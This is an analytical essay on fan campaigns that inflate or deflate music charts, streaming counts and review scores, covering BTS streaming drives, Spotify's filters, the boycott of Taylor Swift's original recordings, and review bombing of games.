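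The measures removed some of the fans' targets. Rankings of individual stars were no longer allowed, and in September 2021 the broadcasting regulator banned talent shows that let fans vote idols to fame. But in 2022 organisers still told Xiao and colleagues that comment control and organised data work were daily routine. 虎嗅网's *清朗行动持续整治饭圈乱象，监管从打投倒奶延伸至平台算法与未成年人保护* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese business site, argues that each ban has produced a less visible substitute, such as private groups. It attributes this to the business of turning fans' affection into traffic, which the bans left largely in place. Toolmakers have also been prosecuted. The developer of Xingyuan, an app for inflating engagement figures, made 8 million yuan from it and was sentenced to five years in prison.

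### Enforcement since 2025

The notice abolished charts of stars but not lists of trending topics, which can still include topics about stars. *Cyberspace body criticizes platforms for harming online environment* (Li, 2025) reports that the regulator took action against Weibo and the video app Kuaishou in September 2025 because celebrity gossip dominated their trending lists. Weibo accepted the penalty, set up a task force and promised to upgrade its algorithms and favour topics of public value, according to China Daily (2025). The reports do not blame fan clubs, and gossip may reach the top simply because many people read it.

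Some measures in 2026 again removed things that fans could compete over. According to *真名回归娱乐圈，“番位游戏”该散场了* (绵一评, 2026), the order of the credits had become a central measure of a star's standing. Since 10 July, television and web dramas have had to list actors under their legal names, ordered by the number of strokes in the Chinese characters, which fan campaigns cannot change.

Most of the year's enforcement, however, concerned fights between fans. In February, the regulator ran a month-long campaign against fan groups that used the Spring Festival television gala, holiday films and sports events to provoke one another. In August, the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu began to act against fan leaders who organise fights, pile-ons or fundraising, according to 南京晨报's *小红书启动抵制网暴、整治饭圈乱象专项行动* (2026).

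Weibo then announced on 13 October that it had muted accounts for abusing athletes, insulting rival fans and stars, and stirring up conflict to attract readers. It had also muted users who urged fans to flood government hotlines with complaints about matters such as a show's line-up. 凤凰网's *微博禁言多名用户* (2026) reprints the notice. The offences Weibo listed do not include liking, replying and reposting to raise an idol's engagement figures, which takes up most of the clubs' time.

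## Mass streaming of K-pop songs, and what charts and platforms remove

Chinese fan clubs try to raise their idols' rankings on Weibo without knowing how it ranks them. Fans who play Korean pop (K-pop) songs in bulk can check their results more easily, because music charts are public counts and platforms sometimes reveal how many plays they excluded. The best-documented campaigns are for BTS, a seven-member South Korean group whose fans call themselves ARMY.

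### Borrowed accounts in 2018

In May 2018, BTS fans wanted the album *Love Yourself: Tear* to reach number one on the Billboard 200, the main US album chart, which counts only American plays and sales. Many of the fans lived elsewhere. BuzzFeed News' *Fans Are Spoofing Spotify With "Fake Plays"* reports that, to get round this, fans in the US opened accounts on music services and sent the logins to fans abroad, who played BTS continuously, often on several devices. Some used a VPN, a service that can make a connection appear to come from another country, and some raised donations to pay for premium accounts. One group said it had given out more than 1,000 Spotify logins.

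The album reached number one, but these logins can't have contributed much. At the time, Billboard counted about 1,250 plays on a paid service, or 3,750 on a free one, as one album sale. An account that streams three-and-a-half-minute songs around the clock plays 2,880 a week, which equals about 2.3 sales at the paid rate. A thousand such accounts would have added about 2,300 sales even if no plays had been removed, and a number-one album usually needs tens of thousands. BuzzFeed News gives no figure for removed plays, and Spotify did not answer its questions about safeguards.

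### The missing views of "ON"

In February 2020, BTS fans aimed for YouTube's record for views in the first 24 hours with the music video "ON". During the campaign, they saw the view count drop. Paper's *YouTube Responds to BTS Video Views Concerns* reports a fan investigation that put the drop at 35 million, from about 83 million to 48 million. *YouTube respond to claims of deleting views from BTS 'ON' music video* (Hale, 2020) mentions claims of between 67 and 100 million missing views. YouTube replied that it is normal for views to "slow down, freeze, or adjust" while it checks that they are real.

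The official numbers are much closer together, differing by about 1%. According to Soompi's *YouTube Announces Official View Count For BTS's "ON" MV 24-Hour Debut*, the public counter stood at 44.2 million after 24 hours, and YouTube's final figure for the same period was 43.8 million, the seventh-largest debut in its history. But neither number would include any views that YouTube removed before the 24 hours were up or never added to the counter. Only YouTube has the records that could settle the matter, so in the petition *YouTube EXPLAIN* fans demanded that the company prove the deleted views were not valid.

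### "Butter" and the ten-play limit

Spotify excluded from its chart 4.9 million of the 12.6 million plays that BTS's single "Dynamite" received on its first day in August 2020, according to Music Business Worldwide's *BTS's Dynamite topped 12.6m streams on Spotify on day one*. One fan responded on Twitter that "we need to work on our streaming strategies".

Water & Music's *Anatomy of a modern pop fanbase* describes how fan accounts agreed on a goal for the first 24 hours, tested how to repeat a song without having the plays filtered out, and turned the results into graphics. These usually advised fans to play two or three other songs between repeats and to switch between several playlists. They also told fans not to use VPNs and to concentrate on their own country's chart, the opposite of what fans had done in 2018. There was no proof that any of this worked, but the fans' own data had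 convinced them.

BTS's "Butter", released on 21 May 2021, had 20.9 million Spotify plays on its first day, a record at the time, but Spotify's chart counted only 11.04 million. Music Business Worldwide's *BTS set new Spotify streaming record with 20.9m day-one plays* (2021) attributes the gap to fans playing the song on repeat. Spotify keeps its chart formula secret, but industry sources told the site that the chart counts only a listener's first ten plays of a track in 24 hours.

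About 3.4 million people played "Butter" that day, just over six times each on average. If Spotify excluded only the plays after each listener's tenth, at most about 850,000 people, a quarter of the audience, can have exceeded the limit, because each of them accounts for ten of the 11 million counted plays and everyone else for at least one. Those 850,000 people must have played the song nearly 22 times each on average to produce the 9.9 million excluded plays, or more if there were fewer of them.

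The filter probably kept BTS out of first place. Manila Bulletin's *Spotify declares BTS' 'Butter' set new record for most-streamed song* reports that "Butter" entered the global chart in second place behind Olivia Rodrigo's "good 4 u", which had 12.2 million counted plays. The chart does not show how many plays of Rodrigo's song Spotify left out, but without the filter she would have needed almost nine million more plays to stay ahead. Fans got the hashtag #InvestigateSpotify trending and asked why Spotify had filtered out 47% of the plays of "Butter".

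Fans can get around a limit on repeat plays by playing the song to more people. On Stationhead, an app where listeners connect their own premium accounts and hear songs together, a fan account's listening party for "Butter" drew more than 200,000 people at its peak, about four times as many as the record labels' official parties. If each of them heard the song ten times in a day, the party would produce two million plays without anyone exceeding the limit.

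### "Arirang" in 2026

BTS released *Arirang*, their first album as a full group in nearly four years, on 20 March 2026, after all the members completed military service. Spotify reported 110 million plays on the first day, compared with 63 million for the year's previous leader, Harry Styles, according to Variety India's *BTS’ ‘Arirang’ Nearly Doubles Harry Styles’ Opening-Day Spotify Numbers* (2026).

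*ARIRANG*, a website made by the fans littletweety89, prorider777 and colleagues, collects the instructions. Its first rule is to play the album from top to bottom as many times as one likes, "without looping". It links to ready-made playlists of one to twelve hours, the longest labelled "overnight", and explains how to run several music apps on one device. Its buying advice follows each country's chart rules. It tells American fans to buy the tracks one by one, and German fans to buy the single "Swim" first and then the rest of the album together, so that their purchases affect both the singles chart and the album chart.

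The Korea Times' *BTS' 'ARIRANG' hits 5 bil. Spotify streams, topping 2026 releases* (2026) reports that by 14 October the album had five billion plays on Spotify and each of its 14 tracks had passed 200 million. One track, "No. 29", contains only an ancient bell tolling. Few people would put it on repeat for pleasure, so its total suggests that many listeners played the album straight through, as the guide asks. But people who just leave an album running would produce the same pattern. Two days later BTS passed ten billion plays for the year, more than double the previous year's 4.5 billion, according to The Korea Times' *BTS becomes 1st group to top 10 bil. Spotify streams* (2026).

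BTS's "Swim" had 14.6 million plays on Spotify's chart on its first day, a third more than "Butter", according to Outlook Respawn (2026). Spotify later named a Drake song as the biggest debut of the year, then corrected itself after BTS fans pointed to this figure. These totals don't show how many plays were removed, so it is unknown how well the fans' campaign got past the filter.

Sales mattered more than streaming on the Hot 100, Billboard's singles chart. Thompson (2026), a critic at the American broadcaster NPR, notes that "Swim" entered at number one because it sold 154,000 copies, although it was second in streaming and 18th on radio. Those sales would not help it in later weeks.

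### What the counters accept

The table lists the known limits. The limits for Billboard, Britain and France come from the *Arirang* guide, which includes them so that fans do not waste money.

| Counter | What it limits | What happens beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify's charts | Repeated plays, reportedly to ten per listener per day (2021) | The extra plays stay off the chart but still earned royalties in 2021 |
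| Spotify as a whole | Plays that it judges artificial | They earn no royalties and count neither in public totals nor in charts |
| YouTube's music charts | Views from paid advertising | They do not count |
| Melon's charts (South Korea) | Plays with the sound muted, since October 2023 | They do not count |
| Billboard Hot 100 | One CD and one cassette of "Swim" per customer | Further copies do not count |
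| British charts | Two copies per customer | Customers who buy more do not count at all |
| French charts | Three copies per customer | The whole order does not count |

Spotify counts a listener's first ten plays of a song and ignores the rest. In Britain and France, if a fan buys more copies than the limit, none of them count. Fans' efforts can also backfire on Weibo, where replies meant to raise a comment's ranking can lower it.

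Spotify has two separate filters. The chart limit applies to anyone who plays a song very often, while the rule on artificial streaming applies to plays that don't reflect "genuine user listening intent". Spotify's *Artificial streaming* says the penalties can include, in serious cases, taking the song off Spotify's playlists or removing it altogether. Spotify's *Artificial streaming and paid 3rd-party services that guarantee streams* says the company corrects its public totals every day and charges labels and distributors for tracks with very high rates of artificial plays.

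Both pages are mostly about bots and paid services. The important passage for fans is in Spotify's advice to artists, quoted in Soundshock Audio's *Spotify urges artists to dissuade fans from inorganic streaming*. Spotify tells artists to "actively discourage" fans from "inorganically streaming your music on loop", and not to support coordinated efforts to play their music inauthentically or explain how to use several accounts. Read strictly, this covers twelve-hour playlists that play while fans sleep. Yet in a March 2026 post, reported in GMA Network's *BTS sets records on Spotify, other streaming platforms with 'Arirang'* (2026), Spotify thanked ARMY for making *Arirang* the most-streamed K-pop album in its history, a record that a coordinated campaign had helped to set.

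YouTube excluded advertising views from its music charts to match the practice of companies such as Billboard, and now ranks artists by what it calls organic plays. The rule is aimed at labels that pay for views, not at fans.

Billboard gives plays on paid subscriptions more weight than free ones. The American fan project ARMY On tells fans on its website, *Eum, eoseo wa, ARMYON-eun cheoeum-iji?!*, that a million premium plays in the US earn seven points and a million free plays earn one. It therefore urges fans who cannot afford a subscription to sign up for free trials. The seven-to-one ratio is the project's own figure. Billboard's ratio for albums was three to one in 2018.

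*Streams with muted sound will no longer count on Melon* (Han, 2023) reports that Melon, a leading South Korean streaming service, is excluding muted plays from all its charts, from hourly to yearly, and that the national Circle Chart was planning a similar filter. Korean commenters quickly pointed out that fans could plug in headphones and leave them on the table, and one was already using an app to get around the rule. Apps can easily detect muting, but it is a poor test of whether anyone is listening. The rule may also matter outside Korea, because Melon has supplied data for three Billboard charts since June 2023, according to Kakao Entertainment's *Melon strengthens K-Pop influence on Billboard in new data partnership* (2023).

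### Loyal listeners and many listeners

In *Unveiling the Listener Structure Underlying K-pop's Global Success*, Nakamura, Nishimoto and colleagues (2025) examined how much of K-pop's success comes from a few people who play it constantly. They analysed about a billion plays from 2005 to 2019 by 55,177 users of Last.fm, a site that records what its members play on Spotify, YouTube and other services. They assigned each track to the genre users had tagged it with most often. For 2019, they compared how many people had played each genre and how unevenly the plays were spread among them.

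K-pop had fewer listeners than established genres with similar numbers of plays, and its plays were spread less evenly among listeners, as measured by the Gini coefficient. They were also spread less evenly than those of four other niche genres that had grown quickly. The most active 10% of K-pop listeners accounted for about 90% of the plays. This pattern was fairly stable over time and similar across countries, including the United States, except in Indonesia, where about 60% of users had played K-pop in 2019 and the plays were less concentrated. Indonesia also had the fewest users in the comparison.

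Nakamura and colleagues think the concentration probably reflects organised mass streaming, among other fan activities. They did not test this, but their data would allow it, since each record includes the second at which the play began. Organised streaming, unlike ordinary devotion, should produce plays at all hours in the days after a release.

The sample is also unusual. About 70% of Last.fm's users are men, while K-pop fans are mostly young women, and the study leaves out South Korea because the site has so few users there. The *Arirang* guide tells fans to connect their apps to Last.fm to count their plays. If fans already did this before 2020, the site attracted the people who stream the most, and the 90% figure is too high for K-pop listeners in general.

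Lee and Parc (2026), in *Too Much Love Will Kill Everything*, argue that fans who push up sales and chart positions confuse loyalty with popularity and unintentionally limit an idol's appeal to a wider public. They also argue that this gives a false picture of musical trends, which weakens competition and innovation. According to Water & Music, fans defend the practice by saying that charts have always been flawed, that buying records is one of the oldest ways to support an artist, and that casual listeners will never spend as much as loyal ones. They also ask who shows which artists are popular, if not fans.

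Lee and Parc are right that a count of plays mixes up how many people listen to a song and how often each of them plays it. "Butter" had 20.9 million plays from 3.4 million people, but another song could reach the same total with six times as many listeners playing it once each. *Spotify Wrapped 2026 Reveals Most-Streamed K-Pop Artists, Songs, And Albums* (Cha, 2026) reproduces Spotify's lists, which hint at the same difference. In South Korea, BTS were the most-streamed artist and *Arirang* the most-streamed album, but only one BTS song, "Swim", made the top ten, at number four. This is what we would expect if loyal fans play the whole album while other listeners pick single songs.

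The claim that campaigns hold an idol back has less support. Nakamura and colleagues found that the share of Last.fm users who played K-pop rose noticeably from around 2017, as did plays of BTS and Blackpink, when fans were already organising. The campaigns may not have caused this growth, but they did not prevent it. A chart of distinct listeners next to the chart of plays would make the argument much easier to settle, and Spotify already gives artists the listener counts for their own songs.

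### Does it change what other people hear?

Nobody has published a direct measurement of whether mass streaming changes recommendations to other listeners. Spotify states that artificial plays "do not positively influence recommendation algorithms". This doesn't cover plays that exceed the chart limit but don't count as artificial, such as the surplus plays of "Butter", for which Spotify still paid royalties. Its recommender may well learn from these plays.

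Even so, they would probably have little effect on what strangers are recommended. In the table from which a recommender learns, a fan's fiftieth play changes only a cell that already shows strong interest, whereas one play each by fifty people would change fifty cells. In the Deezer test, fans reached strangers by placing their song next to songs that strangers also played. Many of the *Arirang* playlists, by contrast, consist of "Swim" and one to eight rounds of the album, so they mainly teach a model that people who play BTS also play BTS. The 2021 advice to put other songs between repeats was meant to get past the filter, but it could do more for recommendations if those songs were by other artists.

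Nakamura and colleagues sorted Last.fm users into ten groups by taste. Of the heavy K-pop listeners, meaning those with more than ten K-pop plays in 2019, 42% were in the group that mainly played pop, and they made up 10% of that group. A recommender that compares people with similar histories could therefore pass songs from K-pop fans to ordinary pop listeners.

The chart can also work as a recommendation, since everybody sees the same list and the press reports who is on top. According to Kpop Juice's *BTS's new song 'SWIM' achieves record streams on Spotify* (2026), Spotify announced that the number of first-time BTS listeners rose by more than 690% after *Arirang* came out. But that week the group also had a Netflix tie-in, appeared on American television and made worldwide news with its return, so the figure doesn't show what the streaming campaign added. Spotify could find out by training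 its recommender with and without the most active fans' plays and comparing what each version would suggest to everyone else.

### Devoted fans, bots and hired imitators

Spotify defines an artificial play by the listener's intent, but its data contain only behaviour. A bot, a fan trying to help BTS set a record and someone who simply loves a new song may all produce thirty plays in a day. Mark Mulligan, an analyst at the research firm MIDiA, asked BuzzFeed News how often a superfan would have to play a track before it counted as fake. He was sure only that plays generated automatically by computers were fake.

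This is why fans object that platforms treat real listening as fraud. They have a good case against calling it fraud, but a weaker one against limiting how many plays count. Leaving out the eleventh play implies no wrongdoing and makes the chart a better guide to how many people like a song. Classing the same play as artificial implies deceit and takes money from the artist. An artist who disagrees can ask the distributor to raise the matter with Spotify, but the help page describes no way for listeners to contest the removal of their plays.

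Fans' own methods can also be hard to classify as genuine support or manipulation. Those who used borrowed American logins in 2018 were real people, but they broke Spotify's rules and misrepresented where they were. Donation accounts pay for other fans' purchases. According to Water & Music, recipients have to show that they have not already bought the release, say where they live and send proof of purchase. Each payment therefore adds a real buyer, though possibly one who would not have bought the song otherwise.

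Article 26 of South Korea's Music Industry Promotion Act forbids music companies to unfairly buy their own releases, or have others do so, to raise sales figures. It therefore appears not to cover fans who act on their own initiative. In 2018, widespread allegations of chart manipulation led the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism to open an investigation.

Companies can also imitate fans. In March 2026, the founders of Chaotic Good Projects, an American marketing agency, said at a live podcast recording that they created fake fan accounts to post, comment and share videos of their clients. NPR's *Is 2026 the fakest year in music?* (2026) reports that afterwards the musician Eliza McLamb wrote about the interview, the agency took its client list off its website, and *Wired* ran an article that called the excitement around one client, the rock band Geese, a "psyop" (psychological operation).

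The band's singer, Cameron Winter, said that the news had shocked the members too and they had demanded an explanation from their label. The label told them it had hired the agency to repost concert clips and get recommendation algorithms to pick them up, not to invent fans or flood comment sections. If that is true, the campaign was closer to advertising than to a shilling attack, though it still misled viewers who thought fans had reposted the clips. A recommender would receive the same signals in either case, and also from a real fan club that shared the same clips.

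Many more people produce ARMY's signals than the agency's. More than three million people played "Butter" on its first day, even if the heaviest listeners produced most of the plays, while a handful of employees can run hundreds of accounts. Many of Geese's fans are certainly real, since the band sold out its biggest tour in 2026, but no published figures separate the people who found the band through the agency's clips from those who would have found it anyway.

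## Taylor Swift's old recordings: demotion by not listening

BTS fans try to raise play counts, but from 2021 to 2025 many fans of the American singer Taylor Swift tried to keep the counts for her early albums low by refusing to listen to them.

The reason was a dispute over ownership, which Jagota recounts in *The Mastery of Swift's Re-Recordings (Taylor's Version)* (2024). A recorded song carries two sets of rights, one in the words and melody and one in the particular recording, called the master. Swift had rights in the words and melodies as the main writer, but her first label, Big Machine, owned the masters of her first six albums. In 2019 a company run by the music manager Scooter Braun, whom Swift accused of bullying her, bought the label for a reported $330 million. A year later he sold the masters to the investment firm Shamrock for over $300 million.

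Swift could not undo the sales, so she recorded the songs again. She released new versions of *Fearless* and *Red* in 2021 and of *Speak Now* and *1989* in 2023, each with "(Taylor's Version)" in the title. They sound almost the same as the originals and include extra songs. Shamrock earned money from the master when someone played an old recording, and Swift did when someone played a new one. The project also aimed to make the old masters less valuable, according to The Nightly's *Taylor Swift got what she wanted*, and the most devoted fans called them the "stolen versions" and refused to play them even if they preferred them, demoting the old recordings and promoting the new ones.

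### Hiding an album

On 8 April 2021, the day before the new *Fearless* came out, the Twitter account Taylor Swift Updates posted a guide to hiding the old one on Spotify, as TMZ reported in *Taylor Swift Exorcise My Old 'Fearless' Album from Spotify!!!* (2021). Nugent lists the steps in *Taylor Swift fans share tips on how to make old ‘Fearless’ album* (2021). Fans had to choose "hide this song" for every track on the platinum edition, the international edition, a radio special and a live record, and then for three remixes and the single "Today Was a Fairytale". Other fans suggested the easier method of making a playlist of songs that Swift owned, setting it to repeat, and stopping the app from adding suggestions at the end.

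A fan account quoted in Lange's *Taylor Swift fans are burying the old edition of Fearless on Spotify* said that hiding the songs would keep the old versions from coming up on shuffle. Hiding a song prevented accidental plays in that person's own app. It is unclear whether Spotify's recommender also treats a hidden song as a dislike.

Not listening to a song is a weak signal for a model that learns users' tastes, because the data look the same as if the user had never heard of the song. Refusing to listen therefore works mainly by lowering play counts, and a group can remove only the plays it would otherwise have supplied. If fans account for 40% of an album's plays and all of them stop, the count falls by 40%, and people who never played the album cannot lower it further.

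The tactic is harder for a platform to counter than mass streaming, because a platform can ignore plays beyond a limit but can't restore plays that never happened. Not listening also breaks no rules. Swift's fans gave up little, since anyone who missed the old "Love Story" could play her nearly identical re-recording.

### How far the originals fell

The table shows how US consumption of the old albums changed when the new ones came out. Consumption is measured in album-equivalent units, which combine album sales, track sales and streams. The *Fearless* figure comes from Jagota, and the other figures come from a Billboard analysis that Radio X (2023) reposted. A dash marks a figure that neither source gives.

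| Original album | New version released | Change in the first week | Change in the weekly average over the next 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fearless* | April 2021 | −19% | – |
| *Red* | November 2021 | −38% | −40% |
| *Speak Now* | July 2023 | −40% | −59% |
| *1989* | October 2023 | −43.6% | – |

The first-week falls somewhat overstate the boycott's effect, because plays of the originals rose before a release as fans prepared for it. Plays of the original *1989* fell by 36.9% compared with their average over the previous 12 weeks. The 12-week figures for *Red* and *Speak Now* show that the losses lasted beyond release week.

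*Taylor Swift’s 1989 (Taylor’s Version) attracted 1,329% more streams than the original*, in Music Business Worldwide, has the best figures for streams alone. American on-demand audio streams of the old *1989* fell 42.7%, from 45.0 million in the week before the release to 25.8 million in the week after it. Radio X gives a fall of 56.4%, but it gives exactly the same number for video streams, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. The new version had 368 million streams that week. The original's loss of 19 million streams equals about 5% of this, so most plays of the new album were extra listening rather than a shift from the old one.

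The original *Fearless* held up better. In June 2021, two months after the re-recording came out, Rolling Stone compared the two versions in an analysis that This Song Is Sick's *‘Fearless’ vs. ‘Fearless (Taylor’s Version)’* reposts. Streams of the original had grown by 10% in a year, while streams across the industry had grown by 15%. Swift's other old albums make a better comparison, since they share her fans and her publicity. Streams of her first album had grown by 27%, and those of *Speak Now*, which she had not yet re-recorded, by 47%. If the original *Fearless* had kept pace with them, it would have had between 15% and 34% more streams. The true effect may be larger, because listeners had no new version to switch to for most of that year.

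The boycott was least effective on the biggest hits. By June the original "Love Story" and "You Belong With Me" were drawing level with the new versions and in some weeks passing them, while the new versions of lesser-known songs such as "Hey Stephen" stayed ahead. Rolling Stone attributes this to devoted fans playing the whole album while casual listeners play the hits, often in the old version. This is consistent with the limit on what a boycott can remove, because a group can take away less of a song's plays when more of them come from people outside the group.

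### What other listeners heard

These counts mostly reflect changes fans made to their own listening. The effect on everyone else was uneven and came through search results, playlists, radio and other people's videos.

In mid-2021, people who searched for "Love Story" or "You Belong With Me" on Spotify or Apple Music saw Swift's original recording first. For "Forever & Always", a less famous song, they saw her re-recording first. Rolling Stone thought that both services probably ranked search results by popularity, and neither would say whether it might override the ranking in Swift's favour. If the results were ranked by popularity, fans' listening changed the top result only for less famous songs, which few other people were searching for.

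Human editors did more for the new versions. Spotify and Apple Music promoted mainly the new versions on their own playlists, though the originals stayed on some Spotify period playlists, such as 2000s Country. On Pandora, where the service picks the songs, the originals remained far ahead. The radio company iHeartRadio promised to play only the new versions, but according to Jagota, the news site Insider found that it broke this promise. In the week the new *1989* came out, American stations played the old recordings 57.4% more than the week before. Shamrock gained only publicity from this, since American broadcasters pay no royalties for recordings.

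TikTok probably did the most to bring the new versions to listeners outside the fan base. By February 2024, users had put the new "Love Story" in over 580,000 videos and the old one in 80,000. People who watch such a video hear the song without having chosen a version. When the old "Wildest Dreams" began to spread on TikTok in September 2021, Swift encouraged users to switch by releasing a new recording for their videos, two years before its album.

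The editors' choices make it hard to say how much of the originals' decline the fans caused. A study by Daniel Winkler, Nils Wlömert and Jura Liaukonytė, summarised in WU Vienna's *Do scandals hurt music sales* (2026), separates the two influences in another case. In 2018, during a campaign to boycott the singer R. Kelly, Spotify removed his songs from its curated playlists and its recommendations, but people could still search for and play them. The researchers used regional differences in demand and the fact that Spotify had removed only some tracks from playlists. Streams fell sharply for the removed tracks but not for the others. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How do musical artists end up getting cancelled?* (2024), press coverage and boycott calls also had promotional effects.

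Swift's campaign was more likely to succeed than the one against Kelly because the people refusing to play her old albums were the ones who had played them most, and they could play the new versions instead. Many who called for a boycott of Kelly may never have listened to him. But the Kelly result suggests that some of the old versions' decline came from editors preferring the new ones, and no published figures separate the editors' effect from the fans'.

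### When the boycott ended

On 30 May 2025, Swift announced that she had bought the masters, for about $360 million according to Media Confidential's *Taylor Swift’s Catalog Surges After Masters Purchase* (2025). Shamrock had reportedly paid no more than that, so four years of refusal to listen had not visibly lowered the price, though nobody knows what the masters would have cost without it. Labels did react to the re-recordings. Music lawyers told Billboard that labels were asking new artists to wait 10 to 30 years before re-recording their songs, instead of the usual five to seven.

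The purchase also removed the reason for the boycott overnight, which makes it a natural experiment. The table gives the rise in plays of each original album. The Spotify figures come from a Hollywood Reporter article quoted in LaineyGossip's *Taylor and her fanboys* and compare worldwide streams on 30 May with the daily average since 1 April. The American figures come from WRGC's *Which Taylor Swift Albums Are Seeing the Biggest Gains* (2025) and compare album-equivalent units on 30 and 31 May with the 11 days before.

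| Original album | New version available? | Spotify, worldwide | All US consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Speak Now* | Yes | +430% | +344% |
| *Taylor Swift* | No | +220% | +484% |
| *Reputation* | No | +175% | +328% |
| *Fearless* | Yes | +160% | +140% |
| *Red* | Yes | +150% | +174% |
| *1989* | Yes | +110% | +41% |

The rise soon subsided. American audio streams of *Reputation* rose from 15.4 million a week to 34.2 million, then fell to 21.1 million the next week, according to Luminate's *Original Recordings or ‘Taylor’s Versions’ … Which Albums Are Swifties Streaming?* (2025). Streams of all six albums were still above their earlier levels that week, and *Reputation* had kept about 30% of its gain.

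One reading is that fans had been avoiding old recordings they missed and now felt free to play them. Streams of "Better Than Revenge" support this reading. Swift had changed a lyric in the new version, which divided her fans (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023), so those who wanted the old words had a reason to return to the old recording. Streams of the old recording rose by more than 600% on 31 May, according to Media Confidential.

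The other possibility is that the news made people curious or that fans were celebrating, and the size of the jump supports this. After a 59% fall, *Speak Now* needed a 144% rise to return to its earlier level, but it rose 430%. *Red* needed a 67% rise after a 40% fall, but it rose 150%. The comparison is rough because the falls are in American units and the rises are in worldwide streams. Daily downloads of Swift's albums also rose from just over 100 to more than 5,000, even though fans who had merely missed the old songs could have streamed them.

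Fans did not switch back to the originals either. If they had been waiting to do so, plays of the new versions should have dropped, but Luminate found no unusual dips, and in both weeks each new version had more streams than its original. The two albums without a new version don't settle whether fans had been avoiding the old recordings. With no replacement to play, fans may have kept listening to the originals and had little to catch up on, or they may have abstained and had the most to catch up on.

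Curiosity and celebration probably explain most of the first weekend's increase, and held-back listening may explain part of what remained in the second week. Individual listening histories could separate these explanations. Fans who had held back would have played the originals regularly, stopped when the new version came out, and resumed in June 2025. Curious listeners would have played little Swift before the news and would soon stop again. Spotify could check this in its own records, and outsiders could try with Last.fm data. Weekly counts for the rest of 2025 would also help, since a return to old habits should last for months.

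### Blocking celebrities in 2024

Swift was also the target of a blocking campaign in May 2024. After the Met Gala, a celebrity fundraiser in New York, TikTok users circulated lists of stars who had not spoken out about the war in Gaza and asked people to block them. They hoped that losing advertising income would push the stars to use their influence (Michigan Public, *On social media, activists used the Met Gala to call out stars*, 2024).

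The only measurements are of follower counts. Swift lost about 300,000 followers on TikTok and 50,000 on Instagram in a week, according to Michigan Public. The news site SAYS found that over the whole of May, Swift lost 357,330 and the singer Billie Eilish lost 644,250. For an account with 100 million followers, a loss the size of Swift's is about a third of one per cent. Know Your Meme noted that a widely shared claim that the reality star Kim Kardashian had lost three million did not match the tracking data. The smaller losses may also have had other causes, since the singer Selena Gomez had been losing Instagram followers before the campaign began, according to Favikon's *What is #Blockout2024 & why are social media users blocking celebrities?*.

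Follower counts are also a poor measure of blocking, because many blockers may never have followed the star. Platforms don't show how often users have blocked an account. Blocking a star doesn't stop advertisements that feature the star, because the advertiser runs them from its own account. This weakens the plan to cut the star's income.

Blocking could have an effect that not listening can't, because it gives a recommender an explicit negative signal, as in X's formula. Favikon, which sells influencer-marketing tools, states that mass blocking makes a star's posts less visible even to people who have not blocked the star, but offers no measurement. Testing this would require view counts from non-followers before and after the campaign, which the platforms and the stars have.

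## Review bombing of films, games, books and restaurants

Most rating sites publish an average score and the number of people who rated, so opponents and supporters can watch the score fall or recover as they vote. People who block a celebrity, by contrast, cannot see how many others have done the same.

### Why low ratings usually move a score more

Suppose 200 people have given an item an average of 4.2 stars out of five. If another 50 give it one star, the average falls to 3.56. If they give it five stars instead, it rises only to 4.36. When m new ratings of r stars join n existing ratings with an average of a, the average changes by

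m / (m + n) · (r − a)

The first factor is one fifth in both cases. The second, the distance between the old average and the new ratings, is 3.2 stars for demoters and 0.8 for supporters. Demoters can therefore move the average further, as in Karan and colleagues' film experiment, and supporters would need 200 five-star ratings to restore it.

Promoters and opponents have equal influence per vote when the average is at the middle of the scale, 3 out of 5 or 5.5 out of 10. Below the middle, promoters have more influence. If the 200 ratings averaged 2.2 out of 5, 50 one-star ratings would lower the average by 0.24, while 50 five-star ratings would raise it by 0.56. But campaigns mostly target well-liked items, so opponents usually have more influence per vote.

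Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, asks reviewers only whether they recommend a game, and shows the percentage who do. If 90% of a game's reviews are positive, it takes nine new positive reviews to offset one new negative review, compared with one if 50% are positive.

### AI music in a game, November 2026

On 19 November 2026, the publisher Nicalis updated *The Binding of Isaac: Repentance+*, an expansion of a popular independent game, with a one-day challenge inspired by *Grand Theft Auto 6*, which came out the same day. A Reddit user soon found the name of Suno, an AI music generator, in the metadata of some of the music files. There were 14 files, seven of them full songs, according to *Nicalis Removed AI Music from The Binding of Isaac* (Serebrennikova, 2026). Valve, which runs Steam, asks developers to disclose their use of AI, but the game's page didn't mention it, according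 to *'Woke Up to a S**t Show'* (McFerran, 2026).

Angry players left negative reviews on the pages of both the expansion and the main game. 2game.info's *The Binding of IsaacにAI生成の音楽 開発元が削除、直近の好評は54%に* (2026) gives Steam's daily counts for the main game.

| Date | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November | 163 | 7 | 96% |
| 19 November | 292 | 33 | 90% |
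| 20 November | 273 | 294 | 48% |
| 21 November | 273 | 210 | 57% |
| 22 November (part of the day) | 131 | 139 | 49% |

The share of positive reviews fell because a few hundred people added negative ones, while satisfied players kept posting at almost the same rate. 2game.info reported that 54% of reviews were positive over the last two days, down from 84% over the fortnight before. That fortnight appears to include 20 November, when the protest had already begun, so the real fall was steeper. On the expansion's page, only 8% of recent reviews were positive.

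Edmund McMillen, the game's creator, wrote on 21 November that he had not known about the music and was having it removed. Nicalis soon deleted the files from the PC version. The reviews may have hastened the removal, but McMillen might have done the same after reading the Reddit post. Some reviewers also complained about bugs. Nobody has published sales figures that would show whether the protest reduced sales.

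### Helldivers 2, where the company gave way

In May 2024, Sony told people who played its shooter *Helldivers 2* on PC that they would have to link an account on PlayStation Network, Sony's online service. Sony's website had previously called such accounts optional for PC games, according to Game World Observer (2024). Players in countries without the service faced losing a game they had paid for. They protested, and so did many Americans, who could easily have opened an account.

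Counts of negative reviews vary widely. PC Gamer reported 84,000 in two days and later 211,000 in total. GamesRadar reported 145,000 from Steam's own graph, and Game World Observer reported 330,000 in three days, based on the tracking site SteamDB. The outlets counted at different times, and players who changed their reviews may account for some of the difference. The game's overall rating fell to "Mixed".

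Sony dropped the requirement within days. Players then began what they called "Operation clean-up", and the game gained over 200,000 positive reviews within about two days, according to Push Square's *Helldivers 2 User Reviews* (2024). Its overall rating returned to "Mostly Positive". Reviewers who edit their own reviews can restore a score much faster than new supporters can. In the example with 200 ratings, the average returns to 4.2 once the 50 opponents withdraw their ratings, whereas restoring it with new ratings would take 200 new fans.

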